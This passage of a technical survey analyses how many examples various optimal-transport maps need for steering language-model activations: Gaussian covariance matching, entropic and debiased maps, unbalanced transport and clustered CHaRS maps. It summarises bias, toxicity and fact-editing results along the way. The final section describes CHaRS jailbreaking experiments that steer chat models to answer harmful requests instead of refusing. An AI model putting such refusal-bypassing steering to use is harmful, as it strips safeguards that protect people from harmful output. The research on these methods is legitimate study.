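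Balakrishnan and colleagues conclude from this bound that the rate depends on the dimension mainly through the effective rank, so these maps can be useful even when d is comparable to n. This is too optimistic for activations, because the conditions on the eigenvalues force the effective rank to grow with d. The trace is at least dc and the largest eigenvalue is at most C, so the effective rank is at least dc/C. If all eigenvalues are within a factor of 10 of each other, the effective rank at d = 4,096 is at least about 410.

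An effective rank of 50 would require the largest eigenvalue to be at least 82 times the smallest. The theorem still applies, but K gets worse. The more detailed version in Flamary and colleagues' appendix requires n1 to be at least a multiple of κ²r1, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of Σ1. Since κr1 is at least d, n1 must be at least the same multiple of κd, and κd is about 336,000 in this example. A low effective rank therefore doesn't make the guarantee available at 2,000 examples.

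The dependence on κ may be partly an artifact of the proof. In simulations with 2, 10 and 100 dimensions, the error fell like n^(−½), as the theorem predicts, even though random covariances like those used tend to have some eigenvalues close to zero. It is better to calculate the actual size of the error directly.

### The first-order error

The calculation is simplest when the two covariances are equal. The true matrix A is then the identity, and any difference between the fitted matrix and the identity is error. Let λ₁, …, λ_d be the eigenvalues of the common covariance Σ, and suppose there are n Gaussian examples per side.

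1. Write the sample covariances as Σ + E1 and Σ + E2, and the fitted matrix as I + H. Putting these into the equation for A and dropping products of small terms leaves HΣ + ΣH = E2 − E1.
2. In the coordinates given by the eigenvectors of Σ, this can be solved entry by entry: H_ij = (E2 − E1)_ij / (λ_i + λ_j).
3. Each entry of a sample covariance has variance λ_iλ_j/n off the diagonal and twice that on it. E2 − E1 has double these variances, because it contains the errors of both samples.
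4. The map error is the average of ‖H(x − μ1)‖², which is the sum of H_ij²λ_j over all i and j.

Together these steps give

expected estimation error ≈ (1/n) Σ λ_iλ_j/(λ_i + λ_j), summed over all i and j, with the diagonal terms counted twice.

The error in the two sample means adds to this error, as it does for the mean shift. The diagonal terms sum to trace(Σ)/n, which is the error from estimating a slope for each coordinate. The off-diagonal terms are the extra error from estimating the correlations.

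For the identity covariance, the sum is d(d + 1)/2, the number of free entries in a symmetric matrix. At d = 4,096 the error is 8.39 million/n, about 1,000 times that of the mean shift. Reducing it to 10% of the total variance takes n = 5(d + 1) examples per side, which is about 20,500 at d = 4,096 and 255 at d = 50.

Relative to the total variance, the error is largest when all the eigenvalues are equal. Since λ_iλ_j/(λ_i + λ_j) is never more than (λ_i + λ_j)/4, this relative error is at most (d + 1)/(2n) for any covariance. But unequal eigenvalues can help much less than the effective rank suggests. In the earlier example, with variance 4,095 in one coordinate and 1 in each of the others, the effective rank is only 2, but the sum in the formula is 8.40 million, compared with 8.39 million when every variance is 1. The relative error halves only because the total variance doubles, and the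 fitted map is as noisy as before in the other 4,095 coordinates.

The formula somewhat underestimates the error when n is only a few times d, because it drops the higher-order terms. Suppose the user knows the target covariance exactly and estimates only the source covariance, with n = 5d and identity covariances. The first-order error is 5% of the total variance, but the exact large-dimension value is 7.8%. The difference comes from inverting the source covariance, which exaggerates errors in directions where the sample variance is small. So 20,500 examples is a low estimate of what a user needs. Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that the fitted map satisfies a central limit theorem when n is large compared with d, so its remaining errors are approximately Gaussian.

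### Fewer examples than dimensions

With 2,000 examples, the source sample has no variation in at least 2,097 of the 4,096 dimensions. Its covariance matrix therefore has no inverse, so Σ1^(−½) in the formula doesn't exist.

One workaround is to use a pseudo-inverse, which inverts the matrix where possible and returns zero elsewhere. The fitted map then erases all variation in the unseen directions. With identity covariances, this removes 51% of the variance of new activations, although the true map would leave them unchanged.

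Another is to add a tiny constant to every variance. Suppose the target sample is large and accurate, and the user adds 0.000001 to the source variances. In an unseen direction where the true variance is 1 on both sides, the estimated variance is 0.000001 in the source and 1 in the target, so the map multiplies the activation by about 1,000.

If both samples are too small, the result depends on how the directions they cover happen to line up. Take two dimensions, identity covariances, and two examples per side, so that each sample lies on a line. Let the lines be 60 degrees apart and each sample have variance 1 along its line. As the added constant shrinks to zero, the fitted map approaches

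T̂(x₁, x₂) = (0.50x₁ + 0.87x₂, 0.87x₁ + 3.50x₂)

around the mean. Its error is 8, four times the total variance, and the best edit would have been none at all.

Flamary and colleagues ran into this problem with images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels. The target images were blurred digits, and they regularised with a weight of 0.000001. The full matrix did badly when n was below 784 and reached its theoretical rate only from about 1,000 images. They then assumed that the map was a convolution, which treats every part of the image alike, and this map reached its theoretical rate from just over 10 images. The assumption fixes the eigenvectors of both covariances in advance, so only one slope per frequency is left to estimate. The coordinates of an activation have no spatial order, so no comparable assumption is available for them.

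### Shrinkage, ridge and projection

Shrinkage replaces each sample covariance Σ̂ with (1 − γ)Σ̂ + γvI, where v is a typical variance and γ lies between 0 and 1. Flamary and colleagues use v = 1. A ridge has much the same effect, but it adds a constant to the diagonal without scaling down Σ̂. If v is the same on both sides, the map approaches the mean shift as γ approaches 1, so choosing γ means choosing a point between the unshrunk map and the mean shift.

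Shrinkage introduces bias by pulling every stretch factor towards 1. Whether it is still worthwhile depends on how different the covariances are. In the earlier example, the target standard deviations are 10% above the source ones, the source covariance is the identity, and the mean shift has an approximation error of 41. With 2,000 examples, the first-order calculation gives a best γ above 0.99, which improves on the mean shift by less than 1%. Shrinking each covariance towards its own diagonal works far better in this example, because γ = 1 then gives the coordinate-wise affine map, with an error of about 7. Neither version can recover thousands of weak correlations from this sample, but a moderate γ can preserve a few strong ones.

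Shrinkage has its largest effect on directions with little variance. If a direction has variance 0.01 in the source and 0.04 in the target, the true map doubles distances along it. Adding a ridge of 0.5 changes the variances to 0.51 and 0.54, so the map stretches distances by only 3%. The mean shift along that direction stays the same because regularising the covariances doesn't affect the means.

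Projection means keeping only the k directions with the most variance (the leading principal components) and fitting the Gaussian map there, so that k replaces d in the error formula. This can lose even the mean shift, because a concept need not lie in those directions. Suppose toxic and non-toxic activations are 0.5 apart along a direction in which each set has variance 0.01. The sets are five standard deviations apart and hardly overlap, yet the pooled variance along that direction is only 0.07. If 50 other directions have variance 1 because they encode topic and style, a projection to 50 components discards the direction that separates toxic from non-toxic activations.

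A simple repair is to apply the mean shift in all d dimensions and match covariances only in the chosen subspace:

T(x) = x + δ + U(A_k − I)Uᵀ(x − μ1),

where the columns of U are the k chosen directions and A_k is the Gaussian matrix fitted within them. What remains is the bias from ignoring covariance differences outside the subspace, including correlations between the kept and the discarded directions. Finding directions of high variance requires no toxicity labels, so the user can estimate U from a much larger collection of ordinary text.

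### Covariance matching in language models

*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) gave an early justification for both kinds of affine steering. Among affine maps that match the means, the mean shift changes the activations least. Among those that also match the covariances, the Gaussian map changes them least, provided both covariances have full rank.

They tested both on short biographies, moving activations of men's biographies towards those of women's before training a classifier to predict the person's profession. The gender gap in the table is the typical difference between men and women in how often the classifier gets a profession right. For Llama-2-7B, they first reduced the activations to 768 principal components. By the first-order formula, this lowers the number of examples needed for a 10% error from about 20,500 per side to about 3,850. They also used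 the maps to reduce toxicity in GPT-2 large.

| Model and measure | No steering | Mean shift | Gaussian map |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, gender gap | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.093 |
| GPT-2, gender gap | 0.168 | 0.094 | 0.070 |
| Llama-2-7B, gender gap | 0.143 | 0.139 | 0.085 |
| GPT-2 large, toxicity rate | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| GPT-2 large, perplexity of its output | 24.7 | 28.0 | 30.7 |
| GPT-2 large, perplexity on Wikipedia text when every activation is edited | 22.6 | 23.7 | 54.0 |

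Matching covariances helped in both tasks, but it lowered accuracy in predicting professions by about one percentage point. In a third experiment, on dialect and sentiment, the two maps did about equally well.

The main danger, shown in the last row, is that the Gaussian map can make the model worse at predicting ordinary text. In the toxicity experiment, Singh and colleagues normally edited an activation only if it was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one. Editing every activation with the Gaussian map cut the toxicity rate to 0.03 but more than doubled the perplexity on Wikipedia text, while the mean shift hardly raised it. This is likely because the Gaussian map adds the term (A − I)(x − μ1) to the mean shift, and this term grows with the distance from the source mean. Activations from ordinary text can lie far from that mean, in directions where the fit is poor. Singh and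 colleagues also fitted the maps on the last token of each sentence but applied them at every generation step, which adds to the mismatch between the activations used for fitting and those being edited.

*SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to change single facts in a model, with far fewer examples than dimensions. For each fact, a language model writes 100 paraphrases of a prompt such as "The US president is". The source activations come from these prompts, some preceded by a sentence that contains the old answer. The target activations come from the same prompts preceded by an instruction that makes the model give the new answer. The map is applied to the last layer's activation at the final token, and only when the prompt is similar enough to the paraphrases.

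Activations at that layer have 1,600 coordinates in GPT2-XL and 4,096 in Llama-2-7B, so the fitted map depends heavily on the ridge, which is 0.01 for GPT2-XL and 0.5 for Llama-2-7B. In any direction where neither sample varies, both regularised variances equal the ridge and the slope is exactly 1. The samples contain at most 200 source and 100 target activations, which together vary in at most 298 directions. On Llama-2-7B, the fitted map is therefore just a shift in at least 3,798 of the 4,096 dimensions.

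Even so, it did much better than a mean shift alone. On 2,000 facts, the share of paraphrased prompts that gave the new answer rose from 35% to 85% on GPT2-XL and from 41% to 82% on Llama-2-7B. On the original prompts, it rose from 85% to 97% and from 91% to 98%. In a smaller test on 150 facts, 50 paraphrases were enough for 92% on the original prompts and 84% on paraphrases.

These results don't show that 50 examples determine a Gaussian map in thousands of dimensions, because the task is unusually narrow. All the examples for one fact are paraphrases of the same sentence. The target activations also all lead to the same next word, so they probably vary less than the source activations. A map that reduces the variation between paraphrases would bring all the source activations close to the new answer, while a mean shift leaves them as spread out as before. Scialanga and colleagues also have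 natural pairs, because each target activation comes from a prompt that is also in the source set. The Gaussian formula ignores this pairing, but a regression could use it.

### Matching one concept instead of the whole covariance

Another way to save examples is to ask less of the matrix. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, replace one concept with another and change the activations as little as possible otherwise. Let m and Σ be the mean and covariance of activations on general text. Let s1 and s2 be the differences between the mean activation for each concept and m. If both concepts are equally common, the map for a single pair is

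T(x) = x + z(x)(s2 − s1), where z(x) = s1ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m) / (s1ᵀΣ⁻¹s1).

The score z(x) measures how strongly an activation expresses the source concept. It is 0 at the general mean and 1 at the source concept's mean, so the edit mostly leaves unrelated activations alone. The edit's matrix is the identity plus a rank-one matrix. The edit sends the source concept's mean to the target concept's mean but doesn't match the two concepts' covariances.

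Σ is still a full covariance matrix, but it can be estimated from unlabelled text, and the same estimate works for every pair of concepts. Gaintseva and colleagues used 50,000 prompts to estimate it and 1,000 for each concept. The map also depends on Σ⁻¹ only through the direction Σ⁻¹s1. For Gaussian activations with a known s1, estimating Σ from n examples multiplies the variance of the score on unrelated text by about 1/(1 − d/n). At d = 4,096, this factor is 1.09 with 50,000 prompts and 5.5 with 5,000. The results on Llama-2-7B stopped changing much at about 5,000 prompts, so the behavioural measures may not be sensitive to this extra noise.

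Using the map to turn toxicity into helpfulness lowered the average toxicity score of Llama-2-7B's chat version from 0.371 to 0.281 at five times the theoretical strength. Scores for helpfulness and four unrelated concepts hardly changed. At the theoretical strength of 1, toxicity did not fall (0.388). On Qwen2.5-14B, the lowest toxicity score was 0.245, no better than with the simpler methods. The simpler methods were reflections, which swap the two concepts in both directions. The experiments did not compare the map with mean shifts, the most common form of steering.

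The one-way map has a clearer advantage on images. When Gaintseva and colleagues changed horses into motorcycles in Stable Diffusion XL, all three methods replaced the horses about equally well. But when the prompt already asked for a motorcycle, the two reflections reduced the image's match with "motorcycle" from 70.7 to about 53, while MidSteer left it at 70.7.

A full matrix need not add computation during text generation if the edit directly follows a linear layer, because the user can multiply the matrix into that layer's weights once, in advance. This works for any affine map that applies to every activation, including the Gaussian map, but not for one that a separate rule switches on and off.

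## Entropic maps

Entropic maps come from the Kantorovich problem with an added penalty that blurs the coupling. Unlike shifts, coordinate-wise maps and Gaussian maps, which need fewer examples because their shape is fixed in advance, entropic maps have no fixed shape. Their estimation error still falls like 1/n in any dimension, where n is the number of examples. But in 4,096 dimensions, the amount of blur that makes the map easy to estimate also makes it send nearly every activation to the same place.

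### The penalised problem

For a strength ε > 0, the entropic problem is to find the coupling π of P and Q that minimises

average of ‖X − Y‖² + ε KL(π | P ⊗ Q).

P ⊗ Q is the coupling in which X and Y are independent. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is zero for that coupling and grows as Y becomes easier to predict from X. At ε = 0 this is the ordinary Kantorovich problem, while a very large ε makes X and Y almost independent. (Some authors put ½ in front of the squared distance, so their ε is half the one used here.)

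The entropic map T_ε sends x to the average of Y given X = x under the best coupling. To compute it for n source activations X_i and n target activations Y_j, Sinkhorn's algorithm works on a table with one row per source activation and one column per target activation:

1. Fill the table with the numbers exp(−‖X_i − Y_j‖²/ε).
2. Divide each row by its sum.
3. Divide each column by its sum.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every row and column sums to nearly 1.

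The entry in row i and column j is then the share of X_i that goes to Y_j. For example, take source values 0 and 1, target values 1 and 3, and ε = 4:

| Step | 0 to 1 | 0 to 3 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.779 | 0.105 | 1.000 | 0.368 |
| Rows | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Columns | 0.546 | 0.307 | 0.454 | 0.693 |
| Rows | 0.640 | 0.360 | 0.396 | 0.604 |
| Columns | 0.618 | 0.373 | 0.382 | 0.627 |
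| Limit | 0.622 | 0.378 | 0.378 | 0.622 |

The entropic map sends 0 to 0.622 × 1 + 0.378 × 3 = 1.76, and it sends 1 to 2.24. The optimal matching sends them to 1 and 3. Both maps give the correct mean of 2, but the entropic map loses about three quarters of the spread.

Each round of the algorithm takes about n² operations, while exact matching takes about n³. Both are manageable at n = 2,000, so speed alone is not a reason to choose the entropic map.

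Steering also needs the map at activations that are not in the table. The algorithm's scaling factors provide this. Taking ε times the logarithm of the total factor for each column gives one number g_j per target activation, called its potential. (The rows have potentials too.) Pooladian and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Entropic estimation of optimal transport maps*, use the formula

T̂_ε(x) = Σ w_j(x) Y_j, with w_j(x) proportional to exp((g_j − ‖x − Y_j‖²)/ε),

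where the weights w_j(x) sum to 1. In the example, the potentials are 0 for the target value 1 and 6 for the target value 3. A new source value of 2 goes to 2.64, and a value of 10 goes to almost exactly 3. No source value, however extreme, can go beyond 3.

With 2,000 targets in 4,096 dimensions, editing one activation takes about as much arithmetic as multiplying it by a full 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

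### The rate when ε is fixed

In *On the sample complexity of entropic optimal transport* (2022), Rigollet and Stromme prove that for bounded distributions and a fixed ε, the average over P of ‖T̂_ε(x) − T_ε(x)‖² is at most of order 1/n. The rate doesn't depend on the dimension or require the map to be smooth. But the theorem bounds only the distance to the population entropic map T_ε. It doesn't bound the distance from T_ε to the Monge map T0, and that distance doesn't depend on n.

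The proof shows why the result does not depend on the dimension. Let p(x, y) be the density of the best coupling relative to P ⊗ Q. For each source activation, the average of p over the whole target distribution is exactly 1. The average over n target examples has a squared error of about Var(p)/n, as for any average of n independent numbers. The potentials maximise a strongly concave function, so small errors like these can move its maximum only slightly. The 4,096 coordinates enter the proof only through p, which is a single number for each pair.

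The difficulty is that the constant can grow exponentially with D²/ε, where D is the diameter of a ball containing both distributions. In the proof, p can be anywhere between e^(−5D²/ε) and e^(5D²/ε), and the concavity is weak where p is small. Rigollet and Stromme say that this exponential dependence is unavoidable in the worst case.

In the standard Gaussian example with 4,096 coordinates, a ball of diameter D = 134 contains all 2,000 activations, so D² is about 18,000. The proof's bound on the squared error of the potentials contains a factor of e^(20D²/ε). Even if ε is as large as the mean squared distance between two activations (8,192), D²/ε is 2.2 and this factor is about 10^19.

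Other results replace the exponential with a power of 1/ε, but this hardly helps in high dimension. *Statistical bounds for entropic optimal transport* (Mena and Weed, 2019) does so for the minimum value of the entropic problem, with a power of about 5d/4, which is more than 5,000 at d = 4,096. The newest bounds are in *Finite-sample bounds for regularized optimal transport* (González-Sanz, Nutz and Stromme, 2026). The paper bounds the squared error of the potentials by a term of order ε^(−(7d+4))/n, so halving ε at d = 4,096 multiplies the bound by 2^28,676. It also bounds the bias in the minimum value by a term of order ε^(−s/2)/√n, which shrinks more slowly with n. Here s can be any number above the smaller of the two distributions' intrinsic dimensions, in line with Stromme's earlier result for the map. At s = 10, halving ε multiplies this bound by only 32.

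*Uniform Statistical Convergence of Empirical Sinkhorn Potentials* (Belomestny, 2026) bounds the largest error of the potential over all activations instead of the average. Its constant is generally exponential too. An exception is when the cost is a function of x, plus a function of y, plus ε times a bounded, regular interaction between the two. The error is then at most of order ε/√n, and no estimator can do better. The squared distance is ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2⟨x, y⟩, so the interaction is −2⟨x, y⟩/ε. For activations of norm 64, it stays between −1 and 1 when ε = 8,192. But when the interaction is weak, the output hardly depends on x.

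All the map results so far assume bounded distributions. Werenski, Murphy and Aeron (2023), in *Estimation of entropy-regularized optimal transport maps between non-compactly supported measures*, allow any source and target with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. They prove a squared error of order n^(−1/3) if the target is also bounded or strongly log-concave (roughly, at least as sharply peaked as some Gaussian). Their estimator splits the data into batches, adds the new activation to the source side of each batch, reruns Sinkhorn's algorithm and averages the results. Steering would require this for every token. Their bound on the variance is the total target variance divided by the number of batches, so 12 batches would leave an error of up to 8% of that variance, although their experiments suggest the true figure is lower.

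### The rate when ε shrinks with n

To approach the Monge map, the user has to lower ε as the sample grows. Pooladian and Niles-Weed assume bounded distributions, a map T0 that stretches distances by bounded factors, and an inverse map with more than one derivative. Let a be the number of derivatives of the inverse, capped at 3, and let d′ be d rounded up to an even number. Up to constants, the map error is at most

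ε^(−d′/2) (log n)/√n + ε^((a+1)/2) + ε².

The first term is estimation error, which explodes as ε falls. The other two are the bias from the blur. Balancing the first two terms gives ε of order n^(−1/(d′+a+1)) and a map error of order

n^(−(a+1)/(2(d′+a+1))) log n.

(The ε² term also has a constant that can be infinite when the inverse has fewer than two derivatives, in which case the bound is empty.)

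With d = 10 and a = 3, the error falls like n^(−1/7), so halving it takes 128 times as many examples. At the minimax rate for a map with three derivatives, n^(−3/7), halving it takes about 5 times as many. At d = 4,096, halving the entropic map's error takes 2^2,050 times as many examples. The recommended ε also barely changes with n, and at n = 2,000 it is still 0.998 times its value at n = 1. In Pooladian and Niles-Weed's simulations, the entropic map was competitive with estimators that reach the minimax rate, so their analysis may overstate the error. But no estimator can beat the minimax rate, and in 4,096 dimensions that rate is also too slow to be useful.

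### What a safe ε costs

The standard Gaussian example shows what the user gives up. With P = Q the correct map is the identity. Janati, Peyré and colleagues (2020), in *Entropic Optimal Transport between Unbalanced Gaussian Measures has a Closed Form*, prove that the best entropic coupling of two Gaussians is itself Gaussian. The cost and the penalty both add up over independent coordinates, so it is enough to find the correlation ρ between x and y in one coordinate. The average of (x − y)² is 2 − 2ρ, and the divergence from independence is −½ log(1 − ρ²), so ρ minimises

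2 − 2ρ − (ε/2) log(1 − ρ²).

Setting the derivative to zero gives ρ² + (ε/2)ρ − 1 = 0, and therefore

ρ = −ε/4 + √(1 + ε²/16).

If x and y are jointly Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the average of y given x is ρx. The entropic map therefore multiplies every coordinate by ρ instead of 1.

When ε is large, ρ is close to 2/ε. If ε equals the mean squared distance, 2d, then ρ is close to 1/d. In 4,096 dimensions, a typical activation has length 64, and its edited version lies about 0.016 from the mean.

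The next table gives the map error for several values of ε. The last column is a rough calculation for 2,000 examples per side. With no edit, the error would be 0.

| ε | Factor ρ | Error with unlimited examples | Error with 2,000 per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 0.0002 | 4,094 | 4,096 |
| 75 | 0.027 | 3,880 | 3,920 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1,024 | about 8,000 |
| 0.42 | 0.9 | 41 | about 8,000 |

At ε = 8,192 the estimation error is about 2, so the factor of 10^19 in the bound was far too large. The map is almost constant, so learning it is little harder than estimating a mean, and 2,000 examples are plenty for that.

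At ε = 3 the population map would be much better, but the sample is too small to estimate it. The squared distances from a new activation to the targets typically vary by more than 100, and a difference of 100 changes a weight by a factor of e^33. One target activation therefore gets nearly all the weight, and the map behaves like the nearest-neighbour map. The best value of ε is around 75, where the map is only 4% better than sending every activation to the target mean.

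Real activations have unequal variances, so the map shrinks some directions more than others. If a direction has variance v in both the source and the target, the formula applies with ε/v in place of ε. At ε = 1, the map multiplies deviations from the mean by 0.998 where v = 100, by 0.78 where v = 1 and by 0.02 where v = 0.01. The outputs always average to the target mean, so the map makes the full intended shift in every direction, but it erases nearly all the low-variance detail that the user wanted to keep.

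T_ε is still the gradient of a convex function, so by Brenier's theorem it is the Monge map from P to the distribution of its own outputs. That distribution is too narrow, but testing whether the fitted map is the gradient of a convex function would not reveal the shrinkage.

### Every output is an average of target examples

Whatever the value of ε, the formula for new activations outputs a weighted average of the recorded Y_j, which vary in at most 1,999 dimensions. The entropic map therefore discards whatever a new activation contained in the other 2,097 or more dimensions, as the Gaussian map with a pseudo-inverse does. If the coordinates are independent with variance 1, the map error is at least 2,097.

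The weights must also be positive and sum to 1, which is far more restrictive. In the Gaussian example, even the best weighted average of the 2,000 targets for each new activation has a squared distance of about 3,860 from the correct answer, or 94% of the total variance. No choice of ε or better algorithm for the weights can reduce the distance below that. Ten times as many targets would lower this minimum only to about 3,770.

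The loss can be much smaller for activations that vary mainly in a few directions, but it affects unusual texts most. If a toxic comment is about beekeeping and none of the 2,000 non-toxic comments is, the edited activation has to be a mixture of activations from comments on other subjects.

### Smaller ε, self-transport and displacements

Lowering ε removes the shrinkage in the population map, but the estimated map still depends on the target examples, so at this sample size it fails for a different reason.

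A more promising idea is to measure the blur and subtract it. Let S_ε be the entropic map from P to itself. Without blur it would be the identity, so x − S_ε(x) is a measure of what the blur does to x. The debiased map adds this back:

T_ε(x) + x − S_ε(x).

Computed from samples, this map outputs the activation x plus a weighted average of target activations minus a weighted average of source activations. Because the output now includes x, the map keeps detail outside the span of the examples.

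Pooladian, Cuturi and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Debiaser Beware*, prove that for Gaussians with unlimited data, the squared error of the debiased map falls like ε⁴ as ε shrinks, compared with ε² for the entropic map. If the source has standard deviation 1 and the target has 1.1, the correct slope is 1.1. At ε = 1, the entropic map has slope 0.878 and the debiased map has slope 1.097.

They also prove that as ε grows, the entropic map approaches the constant target mean, while the debiased map approaches the mean shift. The mean shift is usually a much better fallback for steering, but not always. If the source variance is 1 and the target variance is 0.1 in each coordinate, sending everything to the target mean has an error of 0.1 per coordinate, while the mean shift has an error of 0.47.

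Subtracting the blur can make the map less accurate. For every ε below 2 and any factor, however large, there are distributions for which the debiased map is worse than the entropic map by that factor. Sampling noise is a more practical concern, because S_ε must also be estimated from the data. In a test with a uniform source in five dimensions, the debiased map was more than ten times as accurate as the entropic map. Between Gaussians in 15 dimensions, with a target more concentrated than the source, the debiased map was worse at every ε up to 2. On single-cell data reduced to 30 dimensions, the entropic map was also more accurate when ε was small.

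In the running case, a debiased map with ε = 8,192 is practically the fitted mean shift, with an error of about 4 in the Gaussian example instead of 4,096. That is a huge improvement, but nobody needs Sinkhorn's algorithm to subtract two means. A somewhat smaller ε adds a correction of roughly

(2/ε)(Σ̂2 − Σ̂1)(x − m1),

where Σ̂1 and Σ̂2 are the sample covariances and m1 is the source sample mean. This is a heavily shrunk version of the Gaussian map. If every target standard deviation is 10% larger than the source one, the best ε is about 400, and the correction lowers the error of the mean shift by about 1%.

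Another version averages the displacements T̂_ε(X_i) − X_i over the recorded source activations nearest to x and adds the result to x. Averaging over all 2,000 gives the mean shift exactly. Averaging over fewer makes the edit more local but noisier. With a small ε and P = Q in 4,096 dimensions, averaging 100 displacements leaves an error of about 80. The theorems for the entropic map do not cover this estimator, so a user would have to rely on tests.

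A quadratic penalty can also replace the entropy penalty, spreading each source activation over only a few targets. González-Sanz and colleagues show that the minimum value of this problem estimates W2² with an error of order n^(−2/(d+4)), which they describe as the fastest non-asymptotic rate for any estimator of this kind. This is close to the minimax rate of n^(−2/d), so at d = 4,096 the error also barely shrinks as n grows. A map made by averaging the targets also keeps its outputs inside the span of the target examples.

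The most reliable fix, which also works for covariance matching, is to use the mean shift in all 4,096 dimensions and fit the entropic map, debiased or not, only within a few chosen directions. In five directions of variance 1, the mean squared distance is 10 instead of 8,192. An ε of 0.5 then gives a factor of 0.88 before debiasing, and 2,000 examples are enough for each activation to have useful neighbours.

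### When the two sides should not match in full

Unbalanced transport relaxes the requirement of an exact match, which can change the subject of a text when the two sides have different mixes of subjects. It replaces the two constraints on the coupling with penalties:

average of ‖X − Y‖² + ε KL(π | P ⊗ Q) + τ KL(π₁ | P) + τ KL(π₂ | Q).

Here π no longer needs a total mass of 1, the first term is the total cost under π, and π₁ and π₂ are the marginals of π over X and Y. A large τ brings back the ordinary problem. With a smaller τ, the plan can give some examples less weight instead of moving them a long way. The only change to Sinkhorn's algorithm is to multiply each newly computed potential by τ/(τ + ε).

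In the earlier example, 30% of the toxic comments and 10% of the non-toxic ones are about politics. If ε is small, the best plan that keeps every comment within its subject gives the political comments a mass of √(0.3 × 0.1) = 0.17 and the others √(0.7 × 0.9) = 0.79. This plan is optimal overall if changing the subject adds more than 0.675τ to the squared distance. So τ limits how far the map will move an activation just to correct the proportions.

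Andrade, Peyré and Poon (2026), in *Sample complexity of unbalanced entropic OT*, bound the error of the fitted plan for bounded distributions and most of the usual penalties, including KL. With high probability, the average of any one bounded, continuous function of x and y under the fitted plan differs from its population value by at most order √((log n)/n). If the source and target samples are independent of each other, the bound improves to order 1/√n. It applies, for example, to an estimate of how much mass moves from political to non-political comments, provided the two groups are clearly separated.

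The constant again grows exponentially, this time with the size of the costs and potentials divided by ε, so for small ε in 4,096 dimensions the guarantee is too weak to be useful. Andrade and colleagues also bound only averages over the whole plan, which doesn't limit the map's error at individual activations. The map still returns weighted averages of target examples, so its outputs are again confined to the span of those examples.

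Unequal mass matters most when the user can't choose source and target texts with the same mix of subjects. If the texts have subject labels, reweighting them by subject is simpler and doesn't require choosing τ. The penalty treats an accidental difference in proportions the same way as the difference the user wants to correct. For example, if openly insulting comments form a cluster with 20% of the source and 1% of the target, unbalanced transport may match those comments to the few insults in the target set and leave them just as toxic.

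## Clustered maps and maps trained as flows

An entropic map loses detail because each of its outputs is an average of recorded target activations. CHaRS (concept heterogeneity-aware representation steering), the method of Abdullaev and colleagues, avoids this by adding a displacement to the original activation. The mean shift does the same, but CHaRS computes a separate displacement for each cluster of source activations. Flows use a neural network to compute a velocity that varies from point to point. Both methods have to estimate many more numbers than a single shift contains from a few thousand examples.

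### One displacement per cluster

CHaRS works as follows:

1. Split each set of activations into K clusters with k-means, which places every activation in the cluster whose mean (centroid) is nearest. Record each cluster's share of the examples.
2. Solve the entropic transport problem between the source centroids and the target centroids, with the shares as masses. The solution is a K × K plan.
3. For each source cluster i, average the target centroids using the weights in row i of the plan. The displacement D_i runs from the source centroid to this average.
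4. To edit an activation x, give each source cluster a routing weight w_i(x). This is proportional to the cluster's share times a factor that falls with the squared distance from x to the centroid. Then add the weighted average of the displacements, multiplied by the strength.

With K = 1, this is the mean shift. The theory behind CHaRS treats both distributions as mixtures of Gaussians, so each pair of clusters would have its own Gaussian map with a full matrix. Abdullaev and colleagues assume that paired clusters have equal covariances, which reduces each map to a shift.

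In the earlier case, 30% of the toxic comments and 10% of the non-toxic ones are about politics. If the first coordinate encodes topic (10 for politics, 0 for everything else) and the second encodes politeness (0 for toxic comments, 3 for non-toxic ones), a sharp plan sends a third of the political cluster to the political target and two thirds to the non-political target. The political cluster's displacement averages over these two destinations, which gives (−6.67, 3), and the other cluster's displacement is (0, 3). The political centroid therefore lands at 3.33 on the topic coordinate, where there are no target comments.

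### How many examples a cluster needs

With 32 clusters per side and d = 4,096, the 64 centroids contain 262,144 numbers, far fewer than the 8.4 million in a full matrix. But each centroid has to be estimated from its own cluster's examples. If V is the total variance of activations around their centroid, a centroid computed from n_i independent activations has an expected squared error of V/n_i.

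Suppose each source cluster pairs with one target cluster of the same share p_i, and each activation receives only its own cluster's displacement. The error of that displacement is 2V/(n·p_i), and a share p_i of the activations receive it. The share cancels in the average, so the total estimation error is

2KV/n,

or K times the error of a mean shift when V is the same in both cases. The next table uses V = 4,096 and 2,000 examples per side. Its last column shows how far the true displacements have to lie from the mean shift, in root mean square, before the clusters remove more error than they add.

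| Clusters K | Examples per cluster | Estimation error | Break-even difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 4.1 | – |
| 4 | 500 | 16 | 3.5 |
| 15 | 133 | 61 | 7.6 |
| 32 | 62 | 131 | 11.3 |

A cluster with 1% of the examples has only 20 per side, and its displacement has an error of about 410.

Mixing the clusters' displacements reduces the noise. With routing weights w_i(x), the estimation error at x becomes (2V/n) Σ w_i(x)²/p_i, which equals the mean shift's error when the weights match the cluster shares p_i. If one of 32 equal clusters gets a third of the weight and the others divide the rest evenly, the error is about four times that of the mean shift, compared with 32 times when one cluster gets all the weight.

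These calculations treat the clusters as given, but k-means returns K clusters even when the data have none, and a new sample can move the boundaries between them. For clusters of tokens, n_i should also reflect how many different texts the tokens come from.

Even with many clusters, the map shifts every activation by the same amount in most directions. With K clusters, the weighted average of the displacements is fixed, so the shift can vary in at most K − 1 dimensions (3 for four clusters, 31 for 32). Abdullaev and colleagues prove a related limit of 2K − 2 for the displacements between individual pairs of centroids. They use this limit to build a variant that keeps only the leading directions and performed about as well as the full method.

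### The experiments with CHaRS

The largest set of experiments was on jailbreaking, which here means steering a chat model to answer harmful requests instead of refusing. Abdullaev and colleagues fitted the maps on the last-token activations of 416 harmful and 512 harmless prompts. With 15 clusters, there are about 28 harmful prompts per cluster. They tested seven models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on 104 other harmful prompts.

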